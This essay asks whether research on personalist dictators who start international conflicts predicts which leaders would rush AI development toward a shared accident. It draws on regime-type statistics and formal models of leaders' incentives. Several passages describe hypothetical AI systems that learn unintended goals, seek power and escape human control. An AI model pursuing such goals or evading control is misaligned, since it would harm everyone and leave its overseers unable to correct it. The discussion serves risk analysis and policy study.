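# Do findings about leaders who start wars apply to shared AI accidents?

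## What differs between starting a war and causing a shared AI accident

Political scientists have found that dictators who head personalist regimes start more international conflicts than other rulers do. Starting a conflict here means being the first state in a dispute to threaten, display or use military force, and most such disputes stop short of war. In a personalist regime, one person controls the army, the party and appointments, so no group of insiders can reliably punish or remove the leader. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), a comparison of authoritarian regimes, attributes these leaders' belligerence partly to that missing check and partly to the kind of person who rises to the top of such a regime.

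Some people who write about artificial intelligence extend the finding to advanced AI. They argue that if rulers whom nobody can remove gamble more readily with war, they will also gamble more readily with AI by hurrying its development, spending less on safety and accepting a larger chance of disaster. This inference may be right, but it holds only if whatever makes these leaders start conflicts also affects their decisions when the harm would come from a technical failure that nobody wanted.

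### What an AI accident would be

Researchers worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how this could happen even if the builders mean well. They may specify the wrong goal, or specify the right one and still end up with a system that has learned another. A capable system may also gather power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) focuses mainly on harm as a by-product, for instance when a system uses up resources that people need.

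However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts it as loss of control when people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three kinds of risk. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is when the system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They add a third category, structural risk, where a technology changes the situation people are in so that even competent and well-intentioned people make dangerous choices. Their example is the railways of 1914, which worked as designed. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn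 largely defensive moves into a world war.

Accidents can have structural causes too. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared jumpy braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A head of government would probably cause an AI accident in much the same way, through deadlines and budgets, several steps removed from the failure.

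The structural view makes it harder to predict AI risk from the character of leaders. It assumes that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. If an AI race were entirely like that, it would hardly matter who governs. The Uber case suggests that leaders can still matter, since the chief executive was a large part of the engineers' situation. A national leader also has far more influence than an engineer over the conditions that make an accident likely.

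*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) objects that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better: "A known side-effect is not an accident." Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and that it is useful to distinguish a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system wanted from one they did not. Rob Bensinger added a case that applies to dictators, arguing that someone who tries to seize power with AI and fails to control it has caused an accident, whatever the original plan. Krueger's complaint is fair as a warning about tone, but the replies are more convincing about what the word means. "Accident" means only that nobody wanted the outcome. The leader may have foreseen it and gone ahead, or may never have believed the warnings, and that difference matters a good deal.

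### Four things that change

The first difference is intent. A leader who sends troops across a border intends to do so, even if the war that follows grows larger than anyone hoped. A leader who orders faster AI development creates some risk of losing control of the AI without intending that outcome. That decision does not involve using force, so a leader's belief that force gets results doesn't affect it.

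The danger is also easier to see in war than in AI development. An opposing army has barracks and airfields, and photographs of them can correct a leader who underestimates it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI has no counterpart to a missile count, because progress sits in data, code and private computing clusters. This makes a rival's progress hard to judge. The danger in one's own system may be no easier to judge, since researchers still struggle to understand how AI systems work internally.

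The harm from war also falls mainly on the countries that fight it, at least short of a large nuclear exchange. The worst AI accident would harm the country that raced, its rivals and everyone else. Restraint therefore gives only partial safety, because a leader who slows down may still die in a disaster that a rival causes. Such a leader has to weigh how much the country's own racing raises the chance of disaster, given what its rivals do. Formal models differ on whether the size of a shared loss deters anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no bearing on the decision to race, while in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a large enough loss makes pausing a state's own best choice.

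The last difference is whether people agree that there is a danger at all. Governments on the brink of war argue about who would win and seldom about whether wars happen, whereas with AI people still argue about whether the danger is real. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not cause it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if nobody can yet conceive of it. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable.

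This kind of disagreement weakens the link between checks on a leader and caution. *Strongmen and Straw Men* argues that insiders restrain a leader when they dislike what the leader is about to do. Civilian officials are more sceptical of military force than the officers who back a junta, so they restrain a leader more effectively. By the same reasoning, an electorate or party committee that regards the danger of AI as science fiction will not punish a leader for racing, and may well punish one for falling behind.

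### Accidents a leader survives, and accidents nobody survives

How bad the accident is changes the problem more than anything else. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed twelve published scenarios on scales of severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They distinguish three degrees of loss of control, which they say have rough boundaries. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

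For a leader, the important distinction is between bounded accidents and strict ones, which end in extinction. If a runaway system knocked out power grids and payment networks in several countries for months, the leader would still have to face voters, generals and foreign governments, or find a way to avoid facing them. A bunker, a loyal security service or an engineer to blame would help then, but not after an extinction.

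Some outcomes fall between survivable and unsurvivable accidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that a permanent loss of control could leave humanity alive but marginal indefinitely. A ruler might survive this but lose all power. Someone who cares mostly about power would group this outcome with the unsurvivable accidents, unlike someone who cares mostly about staying alive.

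Leaders cannot choose which kind of AI accident they risk, because the same haste can make all of them more likely. But a president who imagines a bad winter for the power grid will respond to a request to slow down quite differently from one who imagines human extinction.

### Three reasons for running a risk

Suppose three heads of government each approve the same rushed release of a powerful AI system. One enjoys taking risks, another has little to lose, and the third thinks nothing will go wrong. They act identically, and conflict statistics record actions rather than motives. But some of these motives carry over from war to AI better than others.

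A liking for risk seems the trait most likely to carry over from war to AI accidents, because it belongs to the person. If personalist regimes bring risk-takers to power, those leaders will still be risk-takers when they make decisions about AI. But *Strongmen and Straw Men* refers to personal characteristics that make leaders more likely to use military force, which is narrower than a general liking for risk. A former rebel who has learned that violence works may order an attack without liking risk, because the attack seems fairly safe and the expected losses seem small. That lesson has no bearing on whether to trust an untested AI system.

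Some leaders have little to lose from starting a war because they expect to escape the consequences. The same should be true of AI accidents that leave political systems intact, because a ruler who would keep office after losing a war would probably also keep it after an accident that wrecked the power grid. It isn't true of accidents that cause human extinction, since no leader would survive them.

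In the other form, the alternative looks just as bad. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally terrible will build, because 10% is the lower risk. It can make this choice without misjudging the odds, enjoying the risk or being led by a dictator.

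The result depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. If extinction were three times as bad as domination, and Chinese builders were as likely to lose control as American ones, the same figures would favour holding back. Counting domination as a loss of 1, the expected loss would be 0.30 from building and 0.24 from holding back. The physicist Arthur Compton, speaking of the possibility that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere, said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call that an extreme position, but it shows that whether fear of a rival pushes leaders towards the gamble depends on how they rank the outcomes.

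The war findings are least useful for the third motive, believing that the risk is small. Leaders who misjudge a war usually misjudge an enemy, but a leader can misjudge AI just by siding with the less worried experts, which an elected leader can do as easily as a dictator. The type of regime might still affect leaders' beliefs about AI, as it does their beliefs about war, if subordinates are afraid to report bad news. An official who is afraid to report that the army is weak may not report that an AI system failed its safety tests either. This would matter even for accidents that kill everyone, because a leader has to know about a danger to be deterred by its size.

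### Could the race itself end in war?

The main objection to separating war and accident this sharply is that racing to build AI could provoke a deliberate attack. Katzke and Futerman start from an assumption made by people who urge a race, that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If rivals believe this too, they will see the project as a threat to their existence and have reason to strike data centres and chip factories before it is finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or conceivably a limited nuclear strike.

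Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state might avoid that danger and find none of them reliable. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but that requires a race so close that no state has time to spare for safety, so the lower risk of war comes with a higher risk of an accident.

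It is unclear how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think obvious signs of runaway progress could change that, and note that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not free nuclear powers from their vulnerability to one another, which would remove much of the reason to strike. But Karl Mueller argues in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming first strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

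So the objection has force, and for one decision, bombing a data centre, the contrast disappears. Bombing a data centre starts a conflict in the ordinary sense, because someone chooses it, the target is visible, and the attacker presumably hopes to keep the fighting limited. Findings about belligerent leaders apply directly to that choice, but only to the leader who attacks, who is most likely the one behind in the AI race. The leader in front has brought on a war without wanting it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes war arising from an AI race as an unintentional, second-order harm, so for the front-runner it is closer to an accident than to an invasion.

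Deciding to rush AI development is different from deciding to attack, so evidence about which leaders attack does not establish which leaders would rush. The two decisions may even depend on opposite attitudes toward superintelligence. A preventive strike requires a leader who takes superintelligence seriously, whereas leaders who do not are the most likely to race carelessly. Rendall and colleagues observe that the complacency that leads states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI may also make a preventive war less likely.

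## What cross-national studies found about leaders who start conflicts

Researchers who studied regimes and war used to compare democracies with all other regimes, which grouped governments run by party committees with personal dictatorships like Muammar Gaddafi's. By the early 2000s, some had begun to distinguish between kinds of dictatorship. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) extended earlier work with data from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In those data, single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and personalist regimes were more prone to conflict. *Strongmen and Straw Men*, by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, offered an explanation of this pattern and a new test of it.

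### Four kinds of dictatorship

Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether the people in power are soldiers or civilians. In a "machine", civilian officials can restrain the leader, as in communist Hungary. In a "junta", other military officers can restrain the leader, as in Brazil after the 1964 coup. A "boss" is a civilian leader whom insiders cannot restrain, such as Saddam Hussein, and a "strongman" is a military leader whom they cannot restrain, such as Gaddafi or Idi Amin of Uganda.

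Weeks built an index of personalism from eight yes-or-no questions in Geddes's raw data, including whether high office depends on the leader's personal favour, whether the leader controls the security forces, and whether specialists regard the ruling committee as a rubber stamp. The index is the share of yes answers, and the cutoff between constrained and personalist regimes is 0.5.

A cutoff makes the regimes easy to count, but it loses information. A leader with five yeses out of eight counts the same as one with eight, and a leader with three counts the same as one with none. For a country near the line, as China may be today, the label can depend on one or two judgements. The scheme also leaves many regimes out. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, points out that about 30% of the years of autocratic rule in Weeks's data fall into a residual category, "other authoritarian".

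A personalist state can be well organised. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) uses the same concept to study nuclear weapons programmes, and a 2012 draft of the article gives Stalin's Soviet Union as an example of a personalist regime with a highly developed bureaucracy. Personalist rulers have several armed forces and secret police services watch one another, reorganise ministries before anyone can build a following in them, and give important posts to relatives and cronies. Some promote people of little standing because they pose little threat.

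### Why an unrestrained leader might attack

Weeks treats the decision to start a conflict as a weighing of costs and benefits to the leader. Put as a formula, the reasoning is roughly that a leader attacks if

pV − (1 − p)D − C > S

Here p is the chance of winning, V is how much the leader values victory, D is how much defeat would harm the leader personally, C is how much the fighting would harm the leader, and S is how much the leader values the status quo.

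Suppose a leader has an even chance of winning a war and values victory at 12, defeat at −10, the fighting itself at −2, and the present situation at 0. War is then worth 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, so the leader stays at peace. Changing any one of the five numbers can reverse this decision. War is worth 2 if the leader values defeat at −4, 0.5 if the fighting is valued at −0.5, and 1 if victory is valued at 16. A leader who wrongly puts the chance of winning at 70% will think war is worth 3.4. A leader who rates the present situation at −3, because a rival is growing stronger, will prefer a war worth −1. An outside observer would see the same attack in all five cases.

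Six mechanisms might make personalist leaders start more conflicts. Each changes one of these numbers, and the evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

Escape from punishment lowers D. By Weeks's count, only 12.5% of personalist leaders who lost wars lost office within two years. Saddam stayed in power for twelve years after a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, whereas Argentina's officers removed General Leopoldo Galtieri within days of their defeat in the Falklands. But dictators don't often lose wars, so the percentage is based on a handful of cases, and one or two more ousted dictators would change it a good deal.

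Personal protection lowers C, because a leader who answers to nobody can leave the losses from fighting to soldiers and taxpayers. Saddam's war with Iran killed hundreds of thousands of people, but he kept his office and his fortune. This reasoning about who bears the losses is sound, but the conflict data don't measure how well a given leader is shielded.

Ambition raises V. Weeks argues that people who fight their way to sole power tend to be unusually ambitious, and that some want to dominate a region as well as a country. The evidence is mostly biographical. Saddam wanted to lead the Arab world, for example, but so did Gamal Abdel Nasser, and no one has compiled a record of leaders' ambitions to compare with the record of disputes.

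Belief in force also lowers C, because a leader for whom violence has worked before will expect it to work easily again. Weeks applies this to rulers who took power violently and to military officers, whose training makes them readier to see force as necessary and effective. Separate evidence on officers comes from Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam, who collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. They found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. Kim reads this as support for Weeks's assumption about officers. The finding fits the idea that military training matters, but it fits less well with the idea that leaders learn from experience that violence works, since leaders who had seen combat were less likely to start conflicts than those who had served without seeing it.

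Fear of the rival lowers S. Weeks attributes this fear mainly to military officers, who in her account are more likely than civilians to see the existing situation as threatening. It would therefore make both juntas and strongmen more aggressive, and is not specific to personalist rule.

A dictator who surrounds himself with relatives and nobodies, and has the secret police watch them, seems unlikely to hear that his army is weak. This would distort his estimate of p, his chance of victory. Weeks leaves this problem out of the core of the theory and says in a footnote that, for simplicity, the argument assumes leaders estimate their chance of victory without bias. The theory therefore explains why a dictator might accept a danger he sees accurately, but not why he might fail to see one. The results that follow cannot be evidence that dictators fail to see danger.

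### How large the differences are

To test the theory, Weeks looked at pairs of countries year by year. Iraq and Iran count as two observations for 1980, one for whether Iraq started a dispute with Iran and one for whether Iran started a dispute with Iraq. Weeks then used logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each type of regime changes the odds of starting a dispute, allowing for factors such as military strength, alliances and shared borders.

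Weeks expected strongmen to be the most belligerent, with bosses close behind, then juntas, and machines far below. The main finding was that machines are no more belligerent overall than democracies, which suggests that a party committee can restrain a leader about as well as voters can. Regimes without such a committee, and regimes run by officers, started more disputes.

Kim repeated the comparison for 1946 to 2000 with a newer classification by Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which gave nearly 850,000 observations. The table converts Kim's estimates into odds relative to a democracy, so 2 means twice a democracy's odds of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year. The second column adjusts for unmeasured reasons why some pairs of countries quarrel more than others. The third also adjusts for whether the two countries were already rivals. An asterisk marks figures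 that are not statistically distinguishable from a democracy's.

| Type of regime | Basic comparison | Allowing for differences between pairs | Also allowing for rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss (civilian, personalist) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Strongman (military, personalist) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2* |
| Junta (military, constrained) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2* |
| Machine (civilian, constrained) | 1.2* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
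| Monarchy | 0.9* | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Bosses stand out in every column. They also stand out when Kim instead defines the initiator as the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force, and their odds then rise to between 2.7 and 4 times those of a democracy. This check matters because a state that is not the aggressor may still strike first if it expects an attack.

Even at three times the odds, a government is unlikely to start a dispute with any particular country in a given year. Kim also counted all the disputes each country started in a year, and bosses started between 1.5 and 1.7 times as many as democracies, depending on the model. This difference is real, but it is a weak basis for predicting what any one leader will do, since many bosses are peaceful and many democracies start disputes.

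In Kim's basic comparison, machines are about as likely as democracies to start disputes, as Weeks found. But when Kim allows for differences between pairs of countries, which is the approach Kim prefers, their odds of starting one are about 50% higher than a democracy's. Monarchies, however, start fewer disputes than democracies do. Other scholars have suggested that this is because kings share power with councils and relatives. If so, it supports Weeks's broader claim that insiders can restrain an unelected ruler.

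Some of the disputes in the dataset are so minor that no head of government authorised them, which makes them poor tests of a theory about leaders' choices. Kim therefore repeated the analysis, first with only disputes in which a state used force, and then with a separate list of international crises that excludes accidental and unauthorised clashes. The main results held. However, a leader who often takes small risks, such as sending patrol boats into disputed waters, might still refuse to take a large one.

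### Dangerous neighbourhoods

Kim mainly wanted to question the reputation of military regimes. A country with an unsettled border has reason to keep a large army, which can take over the government. Unsettled borders also lead to disputes. Juntas might therefore start more conflicts because of their countries' borders, whatever their officers believe.

The evidence fits this account well. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival. Juntas started more disputes than machines in the basic comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kim controlled for territorial rivalries. And juntas were more aggressive than machines only in disputes about territory. If officers simply liked force, they should have used it more readily over other matters too.

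This counts against Weeks on juntas, and even more against Lai and Slater (2006). Their *Institutions of the Offensive* argued that scholars paid too much attention to whether one person held power, when what mattered was whether a regime rested on a party or on the army. Lai and Slater reasoned that military rulers are insecure because they have no party organisation to keep society in order and the elite together, so they start conflicts abroad to rally support at home. Weeks replied that domestic crises are too rare to explain a regime's general belligerence. If Lai and Slater were right, strongmen and juntas would both start more disputes than bosses and machines, but in Kim's data bosses start the most.

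The strongmen in the third column are also a problem for Weeks, although Kim presents the results as consistent with Weeks's emphasis on restraint. Once Kim accounts for rivalries, strongmen are hard to distinguish from democracies. By Weeks's reasoning, they should be at least as belligerent as bosses, because they are equally unrestrained and also have an officer's training.

The method may partly explain that result. One of Kim's two measures defines rivals as countries that have had at least three militarised disputes over the same issues. If a strongman starts enough disputes with a neighbour for the two countries to count as rivals, controlling for the rivalry hides some of the behaviour being studied. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen their own position. When Kim controls only for rivalries over territory, the strongmen's odds are still about 1.6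 times a democracy's. The evidence that personalist leaders start more disputes is therefore strong for civilian leaders but weaker for military ones, so being impossible to remove may not be enough by itself to make a leader start more disputes.

Bosses stand out from other governments only in disputes that are not about territory. Governments of every kind fight over land, but bosses may also pick fights that others would let pass. That would fit the idea that ambition drives them, though Kim's data cannot show it.

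### Does the prospect of punishment restrain leaders or provoke them?

Weeks argues that dictators are dangerous because they have little to fear. Hein Goemans has argued nearly the opposite for much of his career, in work with Giacomo Chiozza, Alexandre Debs and others. A dictator who loses office is more likely than a defeated prime minister to face exile, prison or death. Goemans and Chiozza therefore distinguish losing office under the normal rules from being removed by force, and argue that leaders who fear forcible removal have reason to fight.

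*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) turns this into a formal model. Two governments in a dispute can usually find a compromise that both prefer to war. But a compromise requires concessions, and a leader who looks weak may lose power. Leaders are more willing to concede when their hold on power depends less on the outcome and when losing power would have milder consequences. A leader who expects to be shot after a coup will concede very little. Goemans had earlier used similar reasoning about the First World War. To explain why governments fought on for four years, he had to consider what losing office would mean for them as well as how likely it was.

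Weeks replies that a terrible punishment matters little if it is unlikely, and uses the 12.5% figure to show that it is unlikely. Whether this reply works depends on how terrible the punishment is. Suppose a boss who loses a war has a one-in-eight chance of being overthrown and killed, while a constrained leader has a three-in-four chance (a figure invented for this example) of being sent into retirement. The boss has less to fear only if death is less than six times as bad as retirement. Most people would consider death worse than that, so on these numbers the boss should fear defeat more.

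The evidence does not settle the argument, partly because the two sides measure different things. Debs and Goemans studied which leaders become involved in wars, and did not claim that military dictators are more likely to start them. They found that the result of a war affects dictators' survival in office more than democratic leaders', with no significant difference between kinds of dictator. This seems to contradict Weeks, but the way they grouped dictators could hide the safety that Weeks attributes to personalist leaders. They divided dictators into civilians, military rulers and monarchs, so the civilian group includes both bosses, who are hard to remove, and the heads of machines, who are not.

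Debs and Goemans found that fallen monarchs, like fallen military dictators, tend to meet worse ends than civilian dictators. By their reasoning, monarchs should be reluctant to compromise, yet in Kim's data monarchs start the fewest disputes of all. Military strongmen fit their argument better. Although bosses start more disputes, strongmen start more full-scale international wars than juntas or civilian dictators, and they also have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination if they fall. Both sides may be right about different decisions. A leader who feels safe may provoke small disputes freely, and a leader who fears for his life may refuse to back out of a large one. These two leaders would respond in opposite ways to a threat of punishment, which matters when the danger is an accident and not an enemy.

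### The regime and the person

Weeks attributes the belligerence of personalist leaders to a lack of restraint and to the leaders' own character. Researchers cannot separate these two causes statistically because they almost always occur together. Saddam was ruthless, for example, and that was a large part of why nobody could remove him. To separate the causes, researchers would need many cases of violent, ambitious leaders whose regimes could restrain them, and many of mild leaders with absolute power, but there have been few of either.

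In one check, Kim followed the same two countries over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. This does not solve the problem, because a country that changes from party rule to personal rule usually changes its leader too.

Jeff Colgan and Weeks examined revolutionary states in a 2015 study. These states have a reputation for getting into wars, and revolutions often bring to power people who have risked their lives for a cause and won by violence. Colgan and Weeks argued that revolutions also tend to produce personalist dictatorships, and that the long-term danger comes mainly from the revolutions that do. This suggests that a violent past leads to repeated conflict only when the leader is unrestrained. The study probably comes closest in this research to separating the leader's effect from the regime's, but it doesn't separate them fully,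 because revolutionaries who end up as sole rulers may have been more ruthless from the start than those who end up sharing power.

A leader's age also matters. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, which covers more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002, found that leaders in general become more likely to start and escalate disputes as they get older. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk of conflict falls as the leader ages. Institutions can stay the same as a dictator grows old, so some of the danger must come from something else. Dictators who stay in power may become more careful, or reckless ones may lose power before they grow old.

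Cause and effect might also be reversed, with conflict turning ordinary dictatorships into personalist ones. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that civil wars do this, because the outbreak of fighting is a temporary shock that changes what other members of the elite want and can do, and the dictator uses the opening to concentrate power. If foreign conflicts did the same, a researcher could find personalist leaders in many disputes even if those leaders had been no more belligerent to begin with. Kim's results are some evidence against this, since territorial rivalries made juntas more likely but had no systematic connection with personalist rule. Kim also measured each regime in the year before the dispute, which helps if the conflict started suddenly but not if tension had been building for a decade.

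*When personalism matters* (2024) extends the pattern to nuclear-latent states, which could build nuclear weapons but have not done so. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such states start more conflicts because, according to the paper, they overlooked how much latent states differ in personalism. Latent states under personalist leaders are more likely to start conflicts than other latent states, and they account for the overall link between latency and conflict. This makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one dataset. But the paper adopts Weeks's explanation, that personalist leaders face no powerful audience and favour force, so it doesn't help show which mechanism is responsible.

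### Beyond the use of force

All of this evidence concerns leaders who threaten or attack another state. Way and Weeks asked whether personalist leaders also behave differently when deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Many earlier studies had found that regime type had little or no effect on whether a country tried to get them, which Way and Weeks attributed to comparing democracies with all dictatorships together. When they separated out personalist regimes, they found those regimes substantially more likely to pursue the bomb, whichever dates they used for the start of each programme and under a wide range of statistical models. They argued that personalist leaders have both a stronger motive and fewer restraints. A small arsenal can protect a ruler, and not just the country, against foreign governments that want the ruler gone, and North Korea sped up its programme after watching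 Saddam fall. A weapons programme also takes years, uses up money that others want and invites sanctions, so most leaders need lasting support from the people around them, while a personalist leader can do without it. In their draft, Way and Weeks also note that nuclear weapons are often popular with the public, including in France, India and Pakistan, so an audience that can punish a leader does not always want the leader to hold back. Of all these findings, this one is the closest to a decision about AI, because it concerns a costly race for a dangerous technology, but Way and Weeks did not measure how carefully anyone handled the weapons.

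## How a leader's calculation changes when the harm is shared

With small changes, the formula for a leader's decision to attack, pV − (1 − p)D − C > S, also describes a leader's decision whether to rush an AI project. The examples below set S, the value of staying at peace, to 0. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what victory or death is worth to a head of government. They are useful only for seeing which changes turn a bad gamble into a good one.

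### The same two leaders in a war and in a race

Suppose two leaders both value victory at 10 and count fighting itself as a loss of 1. The first is certain to lose office after a defeat and counts that as a loss of 20. If p is the chance of victory, this removable leader gains from war on average only when 10p − 20(1 − p) − 1 is positive, which requires p above 0.70. The second leader would mind losing office just as much but has only a 12.5% chance of losing it after a defeat, Weeks's figure for defeated personalist leaders. This secure leader's expected loss from a defeat is 2.5, so any chance of victory above 0.28 is enough. When the chance is between 0.28 and 0.70, only the secure leader attacks.

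Now suppose the two leaders are deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. If both countries hold back, each leader gets 0. If both race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, which each leader counts as a loss of 100. Otherwise, each country has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 to its leader, and for simplicity the loser loses nothing. The race is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 to each leader.

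It is worth −5.5 to the secure leader too, because being hard to overthrow does not reduce the loss from a disaster that kills the leader directly.

Two other changes do make the race attractive. A more ambitious leader who values the prize at 30 would find the race worth 13.5 − 10 = 3.5. A leader whose frightened officials report a risk of 2% would think it worth 4.9 − 2 = 2.9. The leader breaks even at a prize of about 22 or a perceived risk of just under 5%. Either change affects elected leaders and dictators in the same way.

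If the accident is survivable, removable and secure leaders again value the race differently. Suppose the political system survives and the leader's only loss is a punishment of 60. The race is then worth 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 to the removable leader. The secure leader is one-eighth as likely to be punished, so the race is worth 4.5 − 0.75 = 3.75 to that leader.

In practice, haste would risk both kinds of accident at once. The table holds the total chance of an accident at 10% and varies the share of accidents that would kill everyone. It also includes a war at even odds for comparison.

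| Gamble | Removable leader | Secure leader |
|---|---|---|
| War at even odds | −6.0 | +2.75 |
| Race, all accidents survivable | −1.5 | +3.75 |
| Race, one accident in four kills everyone | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Race, half of accidents kill everyone | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Race, all accidents kill everyone | −5.5 | −5.5 |

The secure leader races as long as less than about 40% of possible accidents would kill everyone. So a dictator who believes AI might end humanity can still race where a removable leader would not, if the dictator thinks most accidents would be survivable.

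### The leader's share of gains and losses

In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2007) give a more general account of why leaders fight when their countries would be better off at peace. They define a leader's political bias as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would take 6% of the spoils and controls 2% of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. Because only the ratio matters, a king who owned his whole country and would own everything it conquered would have a bias of 1 and face the same balance of gains and losses as the country. Bias can be below 1, for instance if an elected leader fears losing office over a lost war.

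In one of the paper's examples, two countries have equal wealth and even odds of winning. War costs each country 10% of its wealth whether it wins or loses, and the winner also takes 40% of the loser's. If the countries cannot bargain, a leader attacks only if their bias is above 1.5. If they can bargain, one country can pay the other to keep the peace. Two unbiased leaders will then never fight, provided they keep their promises, because war destroys wealth they could otherwise divide. An unbiased leader facing one with a bias of 3 hands over a tenth of their country's wealth to avoid war. Two leaders with a bias of 3 fight whatever either one offers.

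The model doesn't include accidents, but it does include a cost of war that neither winner nor loser can avoid. If that cost rises from 10% of each country's wealth to 50%, a leader needs a bias above 3.5 to attack. Jackson and Morelli also prove that for any two given biases, neither leader wants war if the cost is high enough relative to the spoils.

A disaster that kills everyone would change a ruler's bias as well as the size of the loss. For example, a ruler who would get three times an average citizen's share of the gains from winning and bear half an average citizen's share of the losses has a bias of 6 (3 divided by 0.5). If the loss is everybody's life, the ruler loses one life like anyone else, and the bias falls to 3. A fully shared loss removes the part of the bias that comes from escaping losses, but some bias remains because the ruler still expects more power and glory from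 winning than other people do.

Even an unbiased leader would take too much risk from the world's point of view. Jackson and Morelli compare leaders with their own countries, but most of the people an AI disaster would kill live elsewhere. Making a government more representative therefore does not solve the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar problem among AI companies, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

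The bargaining half of the model is harder to apply to AI. Two leaders who both value the race at −5.5 would gain from an agreement to hold back, without either paying the other. But without enforceable promises, even two unbiased countries in the model may go to war, and an AI project is easier to hide than an army. Jackson and Morelli also find that citizens can benefit from choosing a biased leader, because rivals pay more to keep such a leader at peace. In their model, at least one of the two countries chooses a biased leader. Voters who expect negotiations over AI might likewise prefer a leader who looks eager to race, and the rival's citizens might make the same choice.

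### Leaders who have less to lose

All of this assumes that every leader counts everyone's death as a loss of 100. In the example, a leader who puts the loss below 45 will race even for the smaller prize. Old age might lower a leader's estimate of the loss, since a ruler of eighty has fewer years left to lose than a ruler of fifty. Concern for children, or for the country, would raise it. A wish to be remembered could discourage racing, because extinction would leave nobody to remember the leader, or encourage it, because an old leader has little time left to earn credit for winning.

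The research on age is inconclusive, because a newer study is hard to reconcile with the finding that leaders in general start more disputes as they grow older. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, looked at close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck largely decides who wins a close election, so countries that narrowly chose the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose the younger one. The countries that got the older leader were much less likely to engage in military conflict. This design isolates the effect of age better, but it covers only elected leaders and doesn't show why the older ones kept out of conflicts. War also seldom threatens a head of government's own life, so we can learn little from either result about how an old leader would weigh extinction.

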